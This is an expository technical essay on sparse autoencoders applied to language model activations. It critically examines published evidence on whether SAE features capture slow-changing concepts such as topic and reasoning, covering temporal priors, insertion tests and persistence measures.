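# Whether sparse autoencoders recover slow-changing concepts in language models

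## Sparse autoencoders and concepts that last longer than a token

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a combination of a few features, ideally ones a person can name. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, and usually on one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. But much of what a text conveys, such as a story's setting or who is speaking, stays the same for a paragraph or a page.

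Critics doubt that SAEs pick up slow-changing concepts well. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the usual features as "token-specific, local, unstable, and noisy". They give the example of a published feature that responds to "The" at the start of sentences. The language model may not represent the slower content, or it may represent it and the SAE fails to recover it. Bhalla and colleagues think the second explanation is more plausible.

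### From a token to a sparse code

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that is used repeatedly in these experiments, an activation has 2,304 numbers. Attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text, mixes content from earlier tokens into the current token's activation. The activation at the word "rose" in a story about baking can therefore represent the topic of baking as well as the word. This means an SAE can get information about context even though it receives only this one vector, but whether its features separate the context from everything else in the vector is still an open question.

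Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, give the general form. For an activation $x$,

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The encoder computes the code $f(x)$, a list with one strength for every feature. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and in some designs small positive values too. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results. These columns are the dictionary, and there are many more of them than there are numbers in the activation. Bhalla and colleagues use about 16,000 for Gemma-2-2B. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty $S$, which grows as more features become active (take a strength above zero). Some designs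 add a term to revive features that never become active.

A toy case with three numbers and four features shows the trade. Let the activation be (3.1, 3.9, 2.0), and let the dictionary hold these directions:

- A = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which fires on text about baking
- B = (0, 0, 1), which fires on past-tense verbs
- C = (0.8, −0.6, 0)
- D = (0, −1, 0)

If the encoder uses the same directions and no bias, it takes the dot product of each with the activation and gets 4.98, 2.00, 0.14 and −3.9. Keeping only A and B gives the reconstruction 4.98·A + 2.00·B ≈ (2.99, 3.98, 2.00), with a squared error of about 0.02. Adding C would remove that error, but if the penalty adds 0.05 to the loss for each active feature, the total loss would rise, so the code stays at two features. On the next token, B might drop to zero while A stays near 5. The code would then separate a slow-changing concept from a fast-changing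 one, though the loss doesn't require this.

### BatchTopK and Matryoshka

Early SAEs used the sum of all strengths as the penalty. This lowers every strength, including those of the features that belong in the code, and so harms the reconstruction. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the $k$ strongest features for each token. BatchTopK, designed by Bussmann and colleagues, keeps the $n \times k$ largest strengths across a batch of $n$ tokens, so one token may use more features than another. In their tests, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. During training, the features kept for a token depend on the other tokens in the batch, but not on which tokens are next to each other in the text. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, and a token's code no longer depends on its batch.

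BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK in both models tested, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, and is now common. Every SAE in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), including the new kind the paper proposes, uses BatchTopK to select features.

The other baseline is designed to fix a problem with large dictionaries. Sparsity rewards an SAE for covering two facts with one feature. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can affect broad features. A feature such as "punctuation mark" may split into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. Or the broad feature may survive but stop firing in some cases, which the paper calls feature absorption. For example, a feature for female names stops firing on "Lily" because a narrower feature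 covers that name. Absorption would be a particular problem for slow-changing concepts, since a "baking" feature that doesn't fire wherever a "dough" or "oven" feature does would turn on and off throughout a text whose topic never changes.

A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls. The training loss is a sum over the nested sizes,

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2,$$

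where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ features (the full version also has the term for unused features). In the Gemma-2-2B experiment the sizes ran from 2,048 to 65,536. The first 2,048 features had to rebuild the activation without help, which pushes them towards broad concepts and leaves the details to later ones. With 40 active features per token on average, the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance against 72% for BatchTopK, and training took about half as long again. In return the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05.

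That test used the first letter of a word, a concept closely tied to individual tokens, so it does not show that the broad features also change slowly. It is also unsettled whether Matryoshka autoencoders are better in general. Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka beat BatchTopK when a classifier could use only a few features. But *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which allows several hundred active features per token, reports accuracies of about 0.77 for both when the classifier uses a single feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear in another training run.

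### Slow, contextual and grammatical

Writers on this subject often run together three properties that a concept can have. A slow-changing concept stays roughly the same over many tokens. A contextual concept is one that nobody could read off the current token alone, however briefly it lasts. Grammatical structure is the way words combine into phrases and clauses. Take this passage:

> Ines unlocked the bakery and lit the ovens. While the dough rose, she swept up the flour that her brother had spilled. At noon an inspector knocked, and she showed him the kitchen.

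| Property | When it changes | Readable from the current token alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The word itself | At each token | Yes |
| Part of speech | At almost every token | Often, but not at "rose" |
| Subject of the clause | At almost every clause | Rarely |
| Event under way (preparing, then inspection) | Once, at "At noon" | Rarely |
| Topic (a bakery) | Never in this passage | Only at words like "dough" |
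| Language (English) | Never in this passage | Mostly |

Whether a concept depends on context is separate from how long it lasts. A reader needs context to tell that "rose" is a verb here and not a flower, but that fact applies to only one token. The fact that the text is in English holds for the whole text, yet most single words are enough to identify the language. Grammar can also connect either nearby or distant words, and "flour" is the object of "spilled", which comes five words earlier.

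Bhalla and colleagues use a simpler division, in which meaning is slow and grammar is local. In a sentence about photosynthesis, they expect a feature for plant biology to stay active throughout and a feature for plural nouns to fire at "plants". This is a reasonable first approximation, and it gives them something to train on. But they formally assume that the high-level content of a sequence hardly changes from one token to the next, which fits the bakery passage poorly at noon, when its content shifts. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) also counts grammatical links between distant words, along with boundaries between events, among the temporal structures of language. An experiment that compares "semantic" with "syntactic" labels therefore does not quite test slow features against fast ones, and a good score on contextual labels need not mean that a feature is slow.

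### Three meanings of "recover"

Two measures are used for how much of the activation survives in the reconstruction. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is $1 - \mathrm{Var}(x - \hat{x})/\mathrm{Var}(x)$, where variance means spread around the average. Normalised squared error typically divides the squared error by the squared length of the activations, without first subtracting their average. The difference matters for anything slow, because a steady component can dominate the normalised error but has no effect on FVE. Suppose that activations alternate between (10, 1) and (10, −1). A reconstruction that always returns (10, 0) has a normalised error of only about 0.01, but an FVE of zero. One that returns (0, 1) and (0, −1) has an error of 0.99 but, by the formula above, a perfect FVE. For an ordinary BatchTopK SAE on web text, Lubana and colleagues report an error of 0.139 and an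 FVE of 0.79.

Neither number says whether a concept has been recovered, and that word has at least three meanings.

The weakest claim is that the concept can be decoded from the whole code. The test uses a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, such as the topic, from activations or codes. A dense probe may use every feature. Because the reconstruction is a linear function of the code, a linear probe on the code can match the accuracy of any linear probe on the reconstruction. An SAE that reconstructs well will therefore pass for most concepts, even if no feature means anything by itself, so a failure would be more informative than a pass.

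In a stricter sense, an SAE recovers a concept only if one feature stands for it. Sparse probes test this by restricting the classifier to a few features. Bhalla and colleagues use 1, 5, 10 and 20, chosen by how much their average strength differs between positive and negative examples. The first-letter task shows that a concept can be decodable without having a single feature of its own. With 40 active features per token, the BatchTopK SAE of Bussmann and colleagues spread the information about a first letter over three features, while the Matryoshka SAE needed one. In their other probing tasks, which cover subjects such as news and professions, Bussmann and colleagues average the codes over all tokens of a text before fitting the probe. This matters for slow concepts because a feature that fires strongly on one telling word can then do as well as one that stays on throughout the text.

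Automated descriptions start with a feature and look for the matching concept. A language model reads passages on which the feature fires and writes a description. A language model acting as judge then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature, and the score is the share of predictions it gets right. On Gemma-2-2B, Bhalla and colleagues found an average score of 0.83 for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across features, but they warn that both the writing and the judging are very noisy. The score also measures only how well a description predicts where a feature fires, so a feature for "The" at the start of sentences could score perfectly.

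The most demanding meaning is causal, and requires that changing the feature changes what the model does. Researchers can ablate a feature (set it to zero) or steer with it (raise it while the model writes). Bussmann and colleagues ablate the features tied to one class and check that a classifier for that class gets worse while classifiers for other classes do not. This is evidence that the features are cleanly separated, but it measures the effect on a classifier, not on the model's own text. Bhalla and colleagues steer with features and have a language model grade whether the output contains the intended concept and still makes sense. Even if steering along a direction pushes the model towards a topic, the model may rely on a different direction when nobody intervenes.

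A method can do well in one of these senses and badly in another, so a claim that SAEs do or do not "recover" topic or event means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

### Learning from slowness

The idea that slowness can guide learning is much older than SAEs and comes from research on vision. *Slow Feature Analysis* (Escalante-B. and Wiskott, 2012) gives the example of eyes moving across a zebra. Each receptor in the retina flips quickly between black and white, but the zebra's presence does not change. A system that finds slowly varying functions of its fast input therefore has some chance of detecting the zebra.

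Földiák (1991), in *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, turned this into a learning rule. He trained a network on sequences of shifting patterns, and it learned to respond to a pattern regardless of its position. The rule uses a decaying trace of a cell's earlier activity, as Rolls and Milward (2000) describe it, so a cell that has just responded to one view tends to become linked to the next.

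Wiskott and Sejnowski (2002), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, turned the slowness principle into an optimisation problem with a guaranteed best solution within a chosen family of functions. Their method minimises the average squared rate of change, $\langle \dot{y}_j^2 \rangle$, of each output $y_j(t)$. Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis*, explains that each output must have zero mean and unit variance, because otherwise a constant output would minimise the objective while carrying no information. Each output must also be uncorrelated with the slower ones before it, so that they do not all represent the same feature. Any later method that rewards slowness needs some similar constraint to prevent constant or duplicate outputs.

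Averaging over time would also produce slow outputs, but it would add a delay and lose fast information. Slow feature analysis avoids both problems. Escalante-B. and Wiskott point out that the function it learns works on a single moment, and that the order of the data matters only during training. A standard SAE also encodes one moment at a time, so its encoder alone does not prevent it from learning slow features. It differs from slow feature analysis in its training loss, which has no term for change between neighbouring tokens. Lubana and colleagues interpret this loss as assuming that concepts are independent from one token to the next.

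## What the standard training objective assumes about time

The loss of a standard SAE has no term for time, but Lubana and colleagues derive an assumption about time from it. They treat training as Bayesian estimation, as Bruno Olshausen and David Field did in the 1990s for sparse coding, the older method behind SAEs. They then measure activations in two language models, find that these violate the assumption, and conclude that SAEs can miss temporal structure. The derivation and the finding that activations depend on context mostly hold up, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them without further evidence.

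### The loss as a prior

Bayesian estimation starts from a prior, which gives each possible answer a probability before any data come in. It multiplies that probability by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if that answer were true. The best answer is the one with the largest product. Here the data are the activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$ of a text with $T$ tokens, and the answer is the list of their codes $z_1, \dots, z_T$.

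Suppose that each activation equals its reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$ plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. For a suitable noise level, the likelihood of $x_t$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2)$. Let the prior probability of a code be proportional to $\exp(-\lambda S(z_t))$, where $S$ is the sparsity penalty. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log P(z_1,\dots,z_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z_t)\right] + \text{constant}$$

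This is the SAE loss, added up over the text, so minimising the loss means looking for the most probable codes under that prior. Because the penalties add up over tokens, the prior for the whole text is a product:

$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp(-\lambda\, S(z_t))$$

When the joint probability of the codes is a product of one factor per token, the codes are independent. All the factors have the same formula, so the codes are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).

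Under such a prior, a baking feature that fired on the last token is no more likely than usual to fire on the next one. If the feature fires on 1% of all tokens, the prior probability that it fires on both tokens in an adjacent pair is 1 in 10,000. But in a collection where baking passages run for pages, a feature that tracked the topic would fire on both tokens in nearly 1 in 100 pairs.

The number of active features must also have the same distribution at every position, so under the prior token 500 needs no more features on average than token 5. How strictly this binds depends on the design:

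| Design | What keeps the code sparse | Active features per token under the prior |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A penalty on the sum of strengths | Varies, with the same distribution at every position |
| JumpReLU, which gives each feature a threshold | A penalty on the number of active features | Varies, with the same distribution at every position |
| TopK | A limit of $K$ features for each token | Exactly $K$ |
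| BatchTopK | A limit of $K$ features per token on average | Varies, with an average of $K$ |

BatchTopK fits the derivation least well. Its limit applies to a whole batch, so an extra feature on one token leaves fewer for the others, and the tokens are not strictly independent. Lubana and colleagues address this by replacing the limit with a penalty for each active feature (a Lagrange multiplier). But in their appendix the factor for a token with $n_t$ active features becomes $\exp(-\lambda |n_t - K|)$, which would describe a softened TopK, because it makes any departure from $K$ improbable even if other tokens balance it out. A penalty per feature would instead give $\exp(-\lambda n_t)$, the same form as for JumpReLU. With this correction, the prior is still independent across tokens, but it no longer favours having $K$ features on each token.

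### How activations change along a text

Lubana and colleagues next compare the prior with activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, a larger open model from Meta, on text from the Pile, a public collection of writing and code. The two parts of "i.i.d." need separate tests because a sequence can be stationary, meaning its statistics are the same at every position, even when neighbouring tokens resemble each other closely. Statistics that change with position are evidence against "identically distributed", and resemblance between tokens and their context is evidence against "independent".

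Their first measure is what they call intrinsic dimension. They take the activations at one position $t$ from many texts, scale each to length one, and compute

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{\text{average of } (u \cdot u')^2}$$

over pairs $u, u'$ from different texts. If all the activations point the same way, every product is 1 and $d = 1$. If they spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, $d = k$. In both models $d$ rises steadily with position. In the version of the paper published at ICLR 2026, Lubana and colleagues plot values between about 90 and 120 for Gemma-2-2B on web text, and between about 65 and 80 on simple stories.

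For comparison, they use a stationary surrogate, made by shuffling the positions within each text. Its $d$ stays nearly flat, which is almost inevitable because after shuffling every position holds a random mixture of early and late activations. This flatness is therefore not a finding about language, though the surrogate is a useful check on sampling noise.

The rise in $d$ is real, but Lubana and colleagues' interpretation of it as a growing number of concepts in each activation is doubtful, because $d$ describes a population of texts. If many thousands of texts all open with the same word and then divide evenly among a hundred topics, each with a direction perpendicular to the others, $d$ is 1 at the first token and about 100 later, yet one feature per token is enough throughout. The formula also doesn't subtract the average activation, so $d$ would rise if a component common to all texts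 faded with position. The absolute size of $d$ is also hard to interpret. For Llama-3.1-8B on web text, Lubana and colleagues plot $d$ beside another estimate of rank, and $d$ is in the tens while the other estimate is in the hundreds.

The second measure, autocorrelation, is the cosine similarity between an activation and an earlier one in the same text, at lags such as 5 or 20 tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a stationary sequence, autocorrelation would depend only on the lag. In both models it also depends on position, so the similarity at a lag of 20 tokens can differ between early and late in a text. The surrogate replaces all the similarities at a given lag with their average, so again it doesn't vary with position by construction. This result is easier to accept than the one on dimension because the conclusion follows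 more directly from what is measured.

The third measure is how much of an activation its context could account for. The researchers subtract the average activation, then find the combination of the preceding tokens' activations that comes closest to the current one. With 500 preceding tokens, these combinations reproduce up to 80% of the variance across texts.

The 80% figure should be compared with a baseline, because any 500 vectors will reproduce a good deal. On average, $k$ random directions in a space of $n$ dimensions capture a share $k/n$ of any vector's squared length. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so 500 random directions would explain about 22% even though they have no relation to the text. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline of random directions and another based on the first token. The gap between 22% and 80% is large, and the evidence is stronger still for shorter contexts.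 The curves they fit to their results give roughly 45% at position 40, where 40 random directions would explain less than 2%.

A harder baseline would use 500 activations from an unrelated text, which would help show how much of the 80% reflects what all activations have in common rather than what this text has established. Activations do not fill their space evenly, and if most of their variance lies in a few hundred directions, any 500 of them might cover much of it. The method also does not "predict" the current activation in the sense of forecasting it, because it chooses the best combination after seeing that activation.

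Even with these reservations, activations are very unlikely to be independent across tokens, because attention mixes earlier content into them and a model could hardly write coherent text otherwise.

### When there are too few features

Lubana and colleagues add a geometric result in the preprint of their paper to connect the measurements to a failure of SAEs. Suppose the activations lie on a smooth surface, and let $m$ be its local dimension, the number of independent directions in which one can move along the surface from a given point. Suppose also that the SAE reconstructs the activations well using $K$ features per token. If $K$ is too small compared with $m$, some neighbourhood contains two points whose codes use different sets of features. They call this support switching, because a code's support is its set of active features.

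Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Let the activations be points in a plane with lengths between 8 and 12, at angles between 0° and 90°, so that $m = 2$. The SAE may use one feature per token, and its dictionary has a direction at every tenth degree. No activation is more than 5° from a feature, so the squared error is always below 1% of the squared length. Now take two activations of length 10:

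- At 44° the activation is (7.19, 6.95), and the feature at 40° is the closest.
- At 46° the activation is (6.95, 7.19), and the feature at 50° is the closest.

The points are only 0.35 apart, but their codes share no features. If a text moved steadily from 35° to 55°, one feature would stop and another would start, and a reader who saw only the code would miss the gradual change. Lubana and colleagues illustrate the same risk with a dialogue that runs through the days of a week.

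The main text of the preprint states the proposition with the condition $K \le m$. To test $K = m$ in the same plane, allow two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). They reconstruct both activations exactly, with strengths 7.19 and 6.95 for the first and 6.95 and 7.19 for the second. Every other point with two positive coordinates also uses these two features, so the main-text version is false for a flat plane through the origin. The appendix restates the proposition with $K < m$. The proof needs this strict inequality because it relies on the data filling a region of more than $K$ dimensions, which $K$ fixed features cannot fill.

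Switching does happen at $K = m$ on some surfaces. If every activation in the example had length 10, the points would lie on an arc, where $m = 1$, and an SAE with one active feature per token would still switch at 45°. This is because one feature can only represent points on a single ray from the origin, and the arc doesn't stay on one ray, whereas the flat plane stays within the span of two features.

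The proof has a further gap because it assumes that the error must be high whenever the data have more dimensions than there are active features. In a small neighbourhood, the error can be tiny. For example, with $K = 1$ and $m = 2$, the single feature at 40° reconstructs every point between 39° and 41° with an error of at most 0.03% of the squared length. The result therefore guarantees a switch somewhere if the data spread further than the tolerated error allows. It doesn't guarantee a switch close to every point or establish how often switches occur along a text. The ICLR 2026 version keeps the argument about independence but omits the proposition.

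Taken at face value, a comparison of the measured dimension with the number of features that SAEs use gives mixed results on whether the condition holds. The Gemma-2-2B SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues used 40 features per token, well under the 90 to 120 dimensions that Lubana and colleagues measured on web text. But in the plots of Lubana and colleagues, the number of features used for Gemma-2-2B runs from about 20 to about 260, depending on the SAE and the position, so some of their SAEs fall below the 90 to 120 range and others above it.

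The comparison would be inconclusive even if the numbers agreed, because $d$ and $m$ measure different things. A curve that winds through a hundred perpendicular directions can have a $d$ near 100 even though its $m$ is 1 everywhere. A cloud of activations that varies strongly in one direction and slightly in a thousand others can have a $d$ near 1 and an $m$ of 1,001. Applying the proposition would require measuring the dimension among nearby activations, at the level of error allowed for the SAE.

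### From the prior to the codes

The argument's main weakness is the step from the prior to what a trained SAE does. A prior describes codes before anyone looks at the activations, but researchers study codes computed from the activations, each of which already contains context. These codes can therefore persist across tokens even if the prior treats tokens as independent. Similarly, someone who guessed the season from each day's photograph alone would still say "winter" for weeks, because the evidence persists from day to day.

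Likewise, if two neighbouring tokens had identical activations, a trained SAE would give them identical codes, whatever prior one reads into its loss. In the proof, Lubana and colleagues set aside the constraint that the encoder computes each code from its activation. This is legitimate for identifying the prior, but it means the result describes a penalty on codes, not the statistics of the codes the SAE produces.

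In the paper's table of priors, the same derivation gives a TopK SAE a prior under which every set of $K$ features is equally likely at a given token. If this prior were a forecast, it would mean that features for "dough" and "oven" fire together no more often than any other pair, even in a cookbook, where we would expect them to. The prior should therefore be kept separate from a forecast of which features will fire.

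TopK SAEs use the same number of features on every token, so if late tokens contained more concepts, the SAE would have to leave some out. But under BatchTopK, early tokens can use 20 features and late ones 60, and the fixed threshold used after training also lets the number vary. The objection that SAEs assume constant sparsity therefore applies to fewer SAEs than its general wording suggests.

The prior can still do harm, especially where a single activation gives only weak evidence. Suppose the direction for baking has strength 1 at "dough" and 0.2 at the following "and", that it is perpendicular to the other active directions, and that each active feature adds 0.05 to the loss. Leaving the feature out adds its squared strength to the error. That is 1 at "dough", so the feature stays in the code. At "and" it is only 0.04, less than the 0.05 for keeping the feature, so the feature turns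 off even though the topic is the same and the activation still carries a trace of it. A prior that favored persistent features might add only 0.01 for continuing an active feature, and the code would then keep it at "and" as well. How often real features flicker for this reason depends on how strongly activations represent the topic at uninformative words, which can't be determined from the loss alone.

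The objective also affects which features an SAE learns. With a per-token penalty, shuffling the activations across the whole collection after computing them would not change the total loss for any given SAE. The training signal is therefore the same whether a concept fires on a thousand consecutive tokens or a thousand scattered ones, so it neither rewards nor penalizes features for being slow.

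Sparsity can work against slow-changing features because it encourages an SAE to merge two facts into one feature, a pressure that Matryoshka SAEs are designed to counter. For example, a baking feature may be replaced by narrower ones for "dough in a recipe" and "oven in a recipe", which activate in turn while the topic stays the same. Lubana and colleagues suggest that such feature splitting may result from the temporal mismatch. But sparsity can produce it regardless of token order, so splitting alone is poor evidence for their explanation.

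The derivation does show that nothing in a standard SAE inherently favors features that last, so any persistence in its features must come from the activations. Lubana and colleagues respond with Temporal Feature Analysis, which assumes independence only for the part of an activation that earlier tokens don't explain. They acknowledge that this assumption could also be wrong.

Experiments are needed to show whether ordinary features persist anyway, and for which concepts. If a feature turns on and off from token to token, the loss is only one possible cause, since the language model itself may represent the concept only at some tokens. Comparing the standard method with one that includes time can separate these explanations only if both use the same activations and similar numbers of features. Otherwise, the second method's code might be smoother only because it has more features or activates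 more of them at each token.

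## Whether ordinary features follow single tokens or the context

To find out whether ordinary features persist, some researchers check which tokens make a feature fire. Others measure how long the activation along a feature's direction stays raised after the feature fires. Their results seem to conflict.

### Inserting trigger words into unrelated text

A language model may work through a problem step by step for hundreds of tokens, so reasoning is a slow-changing concept, though a vague one. Several groups have reported SAE features for reasoning, which they found by comparing texts that contain it with texts that don't. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or only to words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

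They took worked answers to hard mathematics problems (s1K) and general questions (General Inquiry), and used text from the Pile as the non-reasoning comparison. They cut every text to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest strength in it. Then they ranked the features by effect size, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups, and kept the top 100 as candidates.

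For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens that activated it most strongly on average and inserted three of them into passages from the Pile. They also tried inserting short phrases, or words together with their usual neighbours. Of the eight methods they tried, they counted the result from the one that raised the feature's activation most. If a feature tracks reasoning, a few stray words shouldn't raise its activation much. The table gives the share of candidates whose activation rose, with ranges over layers and collections.

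| Model | Layers | Effect of at least 0.8 | Effect of at least 0.2 | Over half of activation on 30 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 17, 22, 27 | 23–54% | 45–83% | 30–78% |
| Gemma-3-4B-Instruct | 17, 22, 27 | 39–66% | 72–90% | 32–71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 19 | 25–46% | 59–77% | 52–69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 26–37% | 67–83% | Not reported |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 6–8% | 43–46% | Not reported |
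| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 1–2% | 43–56% | Not reported |

The paper's headline figure, that 45% to 90% of candidates respond to inserted tokens, comes from the first three models and includes effect sizes as weak as 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means that a passage with inserted tokens scores higher than one without them 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a stricter threshold of 0.8, the range is 23% to 66%. Choosing the best of eight methods also makes finding an effect more likely, although with 500 passages in each group, chance alone would seldom produce one of 0.2.

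The result is weakest for Gemma-2-2B, which is used in many of the experiments on slow-changing concepts. Only one or two of its 100 candidates rose strongly. It isn't clear why, because the models differ in size, training and SAEs.

Ma and colleagues also report that insertion raises features to the level seen on real reasoning text. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct at layer 22, this fits the average better than the median. The average strength of the candidate features rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, about a third of the way to the 144 on reasoning text.

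The insertion test has a more basic limit for slow-changing concepts because it can show that a few words are enough to make a feature fire, but not that the feature turns off between them. Inserting "dough", "oven" and "flour" into a legal contract would probably activate even a good baking feature. Measuring a feature's highest strength in a passage also doesn't distinguish one brief spike from steady firing.

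A more informative measure is how much of a feature's activation falls on a few vocabulary items. For each candidate, Ma and colleagues took the 30 items with the highest average activation and computed their share of the feature's total. That share exceeded half for 30% to 78% of the candidates, depending on the model, layer and text collection. The percentage of such candidates was much lower on s1K (30% to 52%) than on General Inquiry (63% to 78%). Answers in General Inquiry often use stock phrases such as "First, I need to", so even a feature that fired throughout these answers might put much of its activation on a few words. The researchers also picked the candidates for their peaks on reasoning text, so these features may not be typical of the whole dictionary.

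### Counterexamples to the remaining features

Some candidate features didn't respond to inserted words. For up to 20 of these per configuration, Ma and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guess what the feature detects and write texts to test the guess. A false positive was a text without reasoning that raised the feature above half its maximum on reasoning text. A false negative was a paraphrase of a reasoning text that kept the meaning but left the feature below 5% of that maximum. The search ran for at most ten rounds and stopped early once it had found three false positives and three false negatives.

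One feature of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct fired on a solution that began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers" and calculated how many stickers Jane has left. It also fired on an invented passage about stocking a break room with coffee, but stayed near zero on a plainer solution to the sticker problem that also subtracted 4 from 7. Gemini described the feature as detecting first-person accounts with words such as "effectively", "first" and "next".

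Gemini judged none of the 248 features from the three main models to be genuine reasoning features. This is a strict standard, and Gemini also proposed the explanations and wrote the tests. Some of its "non-reasoning" texts are debatable. One describes a person working out whether car tyres need air, which many readers would call simple reasoning. Even so, the sticker example is hard to reconcile with a feature for arithmetic reasoning. The feature seems to depend on a pattern of several words, so it is contextual in a limited sense, but it follows the style of the passage rather than the reasoning in it.

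Ma and colleagues offer a reason why sparsity would favour such cues. Suppose the word "wait" always adds the same direction with strength 1. The reasoning around it adds a vector of about the same length, but this vector varies from text to text and spreads over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. If a penalty on the sum of strengths lowers each strength by 0.2, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8, while nearly all the small components drop to zero. The researchers prove a bound that implies the code then keeps at most about 5% of the squared length of the reasoning vector.

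This argument depends on the concept having no stable direction. That may be true of reasoning, which takes many forms. But a topic such as baking could well have a stable direction, and it would survive the penalty as "wait" does. The failure of reasoning features is therefore only weak evidence that topic features fail too.

Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with its top three candidate reasoning features. None improved accuracy on either benchmark, and one lowered it from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the steering probably disrupted the model's answers generally, and the drop is little evidence of whether the feature represents reasoning.

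### How long a direction stays raised

In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Haoyan Luo and colleagues looked at the activations that follow a feature's firing. They did this before introducing their own method, which learns how long each feature should last. Let $p_t$ be the projection of the activation at token $t$ onto the feature's direction, that is, the dot product of the two when the direction has length one. The empirical persistence after $\tau$ tokens is

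$$R(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_{t+\tau} \mid \text{feature fires at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}{\mathbb{E}[p_t \mid \text{feature fires at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_t]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tokens. The denominator is how far the projection rises above its usual level when the feature fires. The numerator is how much of that rise remains $\tau$ tokens later. Suppose that a baking feature's projection averages 2 over all tokens, 10 where the feature fires, and 4 at a distance of 16 tokens from a firing. Then $R(16) = (4-2)/(10-2) = 0.25$, so a quarter of the rise remains.

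Luo and colleagues measured $R(\tau)$ for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They used Pile documents of up to 1,024 tokens and distances of 1 to 512 tokens. They left out features that fired fewer than 256 times, so the results don't cover rare concepts.

A direction might stay raised only because neighbouring words belong to the same sentence. To control for this, the researchers joined sentences so that neighbouring ones always came from different Pile documents. This keeps the continuity within each sentence but removes the topic shared between sentences.

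In natural documents, the median persistence stayed clearly above zero even at 512 tokens, while in the control it fell to about zero well before that. The researchers summarise the decline with a power law, $R(\tau) \propto \tau^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ was about 0.32 for natural documents and 0.87 to 0.92 for the control. With these values, persistence at 64 tokens would be about 26% of its one-token value in natural documents, but only 2% to 3% in the control.

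So something about the document as a whole keeps these directions raised. But the 0.25 in the baking example could arise in two ways. The projection might be 4 at every token at that distance, which would be a steady signal for the topic. Or one token in four might be another trigger word, such as "oven", with a projection of 10, while the rest have returned to 2. The average is 4 in both cases, and the control doesn't distinguish them because baking words recur throughout a recipe but not in a string of unrelated sentences.

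### What past features add to a reconstruction

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the code of an earlier token helps to reconstruct a later activation. They kept the SAE fixed and added a correction to its reconstruction:

$$\hat{x}^{\text{ctx}}_t = \hat{x}_t + W_{\text{dec}}\,(w_\tau \odot f_{t-\tau})$$

Here $f_{t-\tau}$ is the code $\tau$ tokens earlier, $w_\tau$ holds one weight per feature, and $\odot$ multiplies them feature by feature. If the baking feature had strength 5 at "dough" and a weight of 0.07, the correction would add 0.35 times its direction to the reconstruction of the next token. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 documents and measured the error on 100 others.

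The correction removed 0.89% of the remaining error for BatchTopK on Pythia-160M and 0.61% for Matryoshka when it used the previous token's code. On Gemma-2-2B it removed about 0.40% for both. The gain shrank with distance, to about 0.02% at 16 tokens on Gemma-2-2B. Codes from the shuffled documents gave no gain, so the effect depends on the real context. Between 76% and 91% of the weights were positive, which means most features tended to add a little more of their own direction at the next token.

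One would expect this if the sparsity limit turns topic features off at words like "and", but the effect is tiny. The BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B leaves about 27% of the variance unexplained, so removing 0.40% of that error recovers about 0.1% of the total variance.

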